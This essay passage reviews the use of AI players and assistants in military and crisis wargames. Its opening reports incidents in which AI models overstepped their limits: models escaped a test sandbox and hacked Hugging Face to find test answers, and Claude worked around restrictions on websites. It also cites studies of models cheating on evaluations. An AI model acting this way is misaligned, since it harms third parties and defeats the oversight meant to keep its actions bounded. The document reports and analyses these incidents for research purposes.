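Researchers can also check simulated failures against real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, the models were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, and no human had directed the attack. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

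In the common pattern, an agent with a task and working tools reaches a barrier and finds a way around it. The closest match among the exercises is *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, in which AI attackers targeted the platform hosting the exercise and one looked up published solutions. That study also dates from 2026, so it is safer to treat it as a parallel than as a prediction.

Ordinary tests had also shown models cheating. CNAS reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found cheating in at least one in six successful completions of its hardest tasks. In evaluations published in July, the UK AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to. OpenAI's incident was new in how far the models went to cheat.

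Human-played exercises had included an escape, but not one by agents that wanted a better mark on a test. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario assumed the escape and left the agents' goals unknown. The exercise Epstein used was about the OpenAI incident, so it came too late to predict it.

The crisis games of Rivera and Payne could not have shown the pattern because their players had no tools for leaving the game.

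OpenAI's incident shows that models can do this, since they did it to a real company. It is much weaker evidence of how often deployed systems will. One of the models was an unreleased internal system, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar tests ended without trouble. Public records probably also miss some incidents. CNAS writes that OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack. It also cites an OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". A simulation records every move, whereas a count of real incidents includes only those that someone noticed and disclosed.

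*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts another case from 2026, reported by CNN. That spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The AI players in Rivera's, Drinkall's and Payne's games commanded countries, and none had to write a report that human officials might believe, so a model could have avoided escalation in every one of those games and still have made this mistake.

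## What do human players reveal that AI players miss, and how can the two be combined?

The false intelligence report about the Chinese ship mattered only because officials believed it. Organisers could have used AI players alone to show that a model sometimes writes such reports, or people alone to show how officials react to one. They need both in the same exercise to find out how often officials catch a real model's mistakes. But wargamers disagree about whether AI players belong in wargames.

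### The case for human players

Panda and Reddie write that some wargames train people, while others try to answer a question, often one with little real-world data. No two countries have fought a nuclear war with each other, for example. They consider a game more realistic than a survey because the players' choices have consequences. The data are the players' judgements and the professional habits and attitudes to risk behind them.

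They call it a "category error" to treat a wargame as a search for the best strategy from a set of options. For such a search, a model that can run without breaks would be an obvious improvement on a room of busy officials, but if the aim is to study how people judge, replacing the people removes what the game is meant to study.

This is also why they consider the debrief essential. They want to know, for example, which intelligence sources the players discounted, and whether working in a team made them more aggressive or less. A player might explain that she ignored a satellite report because the last two she received at work were wrong. A model could give the same explanation, but it has never received those reports, so the organisers would learn nothing about how officials treat such reports.

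Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix game as professionals do. Human players arrive with grudges against the facilitator and preferences among the other players, and they forget things. Real decision-makers have similar flaws, so these flaws make a game more realistic.

An organiser could write a grudge into an AI player's persona prompt or delete part of its record of events, but the result would reflect her own guess about how people hold grudges or forget. Cohen points out that even the pattern of human forgetting is unclear.

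Cohen also doubts that an AI player would obey the Chatham House rule, which many games follow and which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. She cites the fact that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The risk depends on the player's tools, since a model with email access might leak but one on an isolated computer has no way to contact a journalist.

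Her last argument is that people play with survival in mind, while a model pursues whatever goal it has. But human players aren't in danger either, and they sometimes take risks in a game that they would avoid in office. Still, they can take imaginary decisions seriously, which may be why nobody used nuclear weapons in the free-play games that RAND's social scientists ran in the 1950s.

### The case for letting AI play

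League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, reply that human games make poor experiments. Most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had too few control games and did not adequately test whether their results could be due to chance. Players differ in background and even in mood from day to day, and the referees and rules add further variation. Even a well-funded programme could not run enough human games to separate all these influences, whereas organisers using AI players can change one factor and run the game again.

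League and Dawson concede that repeating a game does not remove a model's bias, which they compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier.

An essay in War on the Rocks argues that dismissing wargames because they are not "data-driven" is like criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. The comparison suits a game that explores an unfamiliar problem, but it is less convincing when organisers conclude that a new weapon makes commanders more aggressive, because a historian would also need numbers to support such a general claim.

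League and Dawson also argue that wargames should include AI because they expect teams of people and AI systems to make many future decisions. They would therefore widen Panda and Reddie's definition of wargaming from the study of "human cognition" to the study of "decision-maker cognition". They add that a government may be better at predicting an adversary if it knows what advice the adversary's AI models tend to give.

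In the October 2025 version of their review, Matlin and colleagues say that AI systems are quickly approaching expert skill in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. They were more cautious in the first version, rating models less useful in tactical and operational games, where the players' experience and the experts' feedback often matter more than the outcome. They also warned that models may flatter the people running a game by confirming their assumptions.

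Even if Matlin and colleagues are right about planning, that would not answer Panda and Reddie's objection, because a model that plans better than any general could be a valuable adviser but still a bad stand-in for a general in a wargame.

### How much of this is a real disagreement?

Panda and Reddie agree with League and Dawson that games with only AI players show much more about models than about how people would fight a war. Whether to call these games wargames is mostly a matter of terminology, because the results are evidence of the same thing under either name.

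They differ more over who will make the decisions. Panda and Reddie wrote in April 2026 that people still appeared to control the likely course of a nuclear war. Cohen allows an exception to her argument if models will replace people in strategic decisions. But the model that wrote the report about the Chinese ship did not replace a commander, so her exception should also cover models that only inform decisions.

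League and Dawson propose three studies, in order of priority:

1. **Find the source of escalation.** Researchers would play one scenario a few hundred times with a single fixed version of a model. They would vary whether players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a menu.
2. **Find where models stop reasoning and start reciting.** Researchers would begin with an accurate historical scenario and change it step by step until the model no longer repeats what happened. League and Dawson expect that more detailed information about the game would encourage new moves.
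3. **Test other models.** Researchers would repeat the work to learn whether the findings apply to language models in general or only to particular ones.

They recommend storing models locally so that a company cannot update one halfway through a study. This would rule out some of the newest commercial models, which may be the ones officials use, so researchers would have to compare the local models with the commercial ones.

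The first study is cheap and would help settle whether escalation comes from the training texts or from the game. But it uses only one model, whose biases could skew every run in the same direction. A larger gap is that none of the three studies includes human players. League and Dawson separately suggest comparing AI play with human play, but their main reason for including AI is that people and models will make decisions together. The three studies would not show how such teams behave.

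### Simulating first, then inviting people

One way to combine the methods is to use AI players to choose the scenario for a human game. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by the wargaming practitioner James Moorhouse, recommends many quick AI runs with different starting conditions and enemy moves, followed by a few human games on the branches that matter. With so few human games, a badly chosen scenario wastes much of the budget. Moorhouse writes from experience and reports no comparison with scenarios that experts chose without AI runs.

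The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL, 2025) automated a similar loop to test whether a language model could take over from the analyst who writes plans for a military simulation program and studies the results to find the best ones.

Organisers risk preparing only for situations the models reach. In the 2023 Taiwan game, GPT-4 never proposed the naval escorts that the human committee chose. A thousand preliminary runs with that model might have contained no escorts, and the organisers might have had no rules for them. Organisers can reduce this risk by choosing branches for their consequences rather than their frequency, and by reserving one human game for a scenario that experts consider important but the models rarely produced.

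### People against AI opponents

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* makes a practical case for AI opponents. It is hard to get a general to spend a day at a Washington think tank, and much harder to get Chinese or Russian citizens with government connections. Organisers usually ask an American to play China instead. To be useful, an AI opponent therefore only has to play China at least as well as that American, not as well as a Chinese official. Testing whether it does would require running the same game with each kind of opponent.

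The US Marine Corps has organised a larger contest. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that service members, government civilians and contractors could apply to play online against an AI opponent in battles with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The contest is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet.

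Mindgame will provide little evidence about language models as players, because the opponent, from the company Strategy Robot, uses computational game theory. The only language model Harper mentions is in a review tool, which players can ask about their strengths and weaknesses after a game. The tournament could still show what people notice about an AI opponent that its developers missed, particularly if the organisers publish the moves that beat it as well as the scores.

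*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which people played the game Werewolf with language models. In each of 20 games, one person played with seven models. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who choose a victim each night. By day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to eliminate a suspect.

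| The person's side | Wins with one person and seven models | Wins in comparable games with only models |
|---|---|---|
| Good team | 7 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Werewolves | 8 of 10 | 9 of 20 |

He and colleagues describe the mixed games as broadly consistent with the others. But the werewolves went from losing slightly more than half their games to winning most of them, which would be a large effect if real. With so few games, both differences could easily be due to chance.

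The choice of people also limits the result. He and colleagues recruited 20 people and kept 12, dropping those who answered a questionnaire unusually quickly or slowly and those who gave the most accommodating answers. The models' conversation was also strangely uniform. In one published discussion, all seven models opened with one of the same two sentences, though the game's software may be partly responsible. A person would stand out among them and might soon learn to predict them, so someone who beat the models would not necessarily beat other people.

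### People with AI assistants

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, tested in April 2025. Six people worked together on a geopolitical crisis, and each chose an AI assistant from six personas, including a pacifist, an aggressor and a strategist.

Three-quarters of the participants said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and the same share said it had helped them or their team. Three-quarters of the six participants would not be a whole number, so probably only four answered the survey and three of them agreed. A new option is not necessarily a good one, and there was no group without assistants for comparison.

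The players were generally receptive to the assistant's advice, and everyone who answered the survey agreed that it "seemed accurate". But only one player, who had far more experience of writing prompts than the rest, explicitly asked for sources and reasoning. Players who don't ask for these could accept a false report. An exercise with only AI players could not have revealed this behaviour, and neither could one in which a facilitator read out an imaginary assistant's advice.

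The choice of model can also limit the options people see. In earlier tests, Brennan and colleagues found that Mistral 7B often steered towards negotiation even when its persona called for something else, and that GPT-3.5 did so less. An official who picked the "aggressor" persona to hear the military case might therefore have received a diplomatic one without realising it.

Such experiments are rare. Matlin and colleagues call open-ended games that mix people and AI "notably underexplored". In existing mixed games, one AI player typically joins a group of people in an online board game, often without their knowledge. These games test whether the AI can pass as a person, but an official will usually know that her assistant is a machine, which may change how much she trusts it.

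### Models as assistants to the organisers

Both sides of the dispute accept using AI to prepare and analyse games, tasks that do not require a model to imitate human judgement. Panda and Reddie suggest that models could draft injects, prepare answers to players' likely questions and check a scenario for contradictions before anyone plays it. After the game, models could search hundreds of pages of notes for places where a player's stated reasons did not fit her decision.

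The US Army War College has tried using language models to assist referees. According to a September 2025 article in War Room, its online journal, students spent three days planning both sides of a war over Taiwan. Teachers decided the results of large battles, and a model filled in the losses and wrote intelligence reports. The teachers were pleased that they no longer needed a heavy rulebook, but they had to correct details the model invented.

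They also let the model choose the criteria for comparing the two sides' plans. It chose the balance between risk and decisiveness, the coordination of different kinds of forces, and work with allies, which roughly matched the curriculum. If the criteria had not matched, students could have lost a turn for reasons that nobody had taught them or agreed on. Organisers can avoid this by writing the criteria themselves before play starts.

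The US Naval War College tried AI analysis in Global 21, its largest wargame, with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk explain in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that the organisers kept the AI system's findings separate from the analysts' before comparing the two. This is a sensible precaution, since analysts who read the AI's summary first may look only for what it mentions. Compton and colleagues warn that AI tools can fail to recognise which player decisions mattered. The new AI and simulation tools also required more staff, computers and space.

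Some of what a human game reveals is missing from the notes. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) gives the example of a player who goes quiet because her boss is sitting beside her. A transcript may show that she stopped talking, but not why. Moorhouse also wants a person to record the moments when the group dismisses an enemy move with "that would never happen", because these are often among the most useful of the day. A model summarising the discussion might reasonably leave out an idea that everyone rejected.

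### A bank run with people and live AI agents

A fuller combination would give AI agents the roles that AI systems would have in reality and give people the rest. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in deposits and $150 million in cash. AI agents manage $200 million of the deposits for customers. At 9 a.m., a false post claims that the bank has lost huge sums on property loans.

| Seat | Player |
|---|---|
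| Chief executive, treasurer, press officer and regulator | People who do these jobs |
| Agents that manage customers' money | Live AI agents |
| The treasurer's assistant, which forecasts withdrawals | A live AI agent |
| All other customers | A rule: they withdraw $10 million an hour |
| Referee | A ledger for the money, and a person for everything else |

How much the people can do depends on how fast the agents withdraw their money. If the agents all withdraw their $200 million within ten minutes, the bank runs out of cash before the executives have finished their first call. If the withdrawals are spread over four hours, the bank loses $60 million an hour, including $10 million an hour from other customers, and its cash lasts two and a half hours. An emergency loan takes two hours to arrange, so the executives can save the bank if they ask for one within the first 30 minutes.

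The organisers should test which of these will happen. They would build the agents with the same models, tools and instructions as real products, and run them on an offline copy of the bank's systems. Before inviting anyone, they would run the morning a few hundred times with different wordings of the post and with AI players in the human seats. These runs would show how quickly the agents tend to react, but the organisers would not treat them as evidence of how executives would react. They would then pick one fast and one slow version for the human teams.

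Eight teams might take part, four with the treasurer's assistant and four without, which is too few for a precise comparison. Even if all four teams with the assistant lost the bank and only one of the teams without it did, the difference would not be statistically significant. The human sessions would mainly show how people reach their decisions, such as whether the treasurer phones someone she knows at the central bank or waits for the lawyer.

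The two kinds of player would also affect each other. A press officer under pressure might write that "there is no cause for alarm", and the customers' agents might treat the statement as a reason to withdraw. The organisers could later replay each of the eight teams' statements to the agents 100 times. Those 800 replays would measure quite precisely how the agents respond to words that real press officers wrote in a hurry, but they would cover only eight statements.

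In one session, the organisers could also plant an error in the assistant's data, such as $510 million in cash instead of $150 million, and then check the log to see whether the assistant flagged it. In the debrief, the facilitator should ask the treasurer whether she questioned the figure, and only then show her the log, because she may otherwise remember having doubts that she never mentioned.
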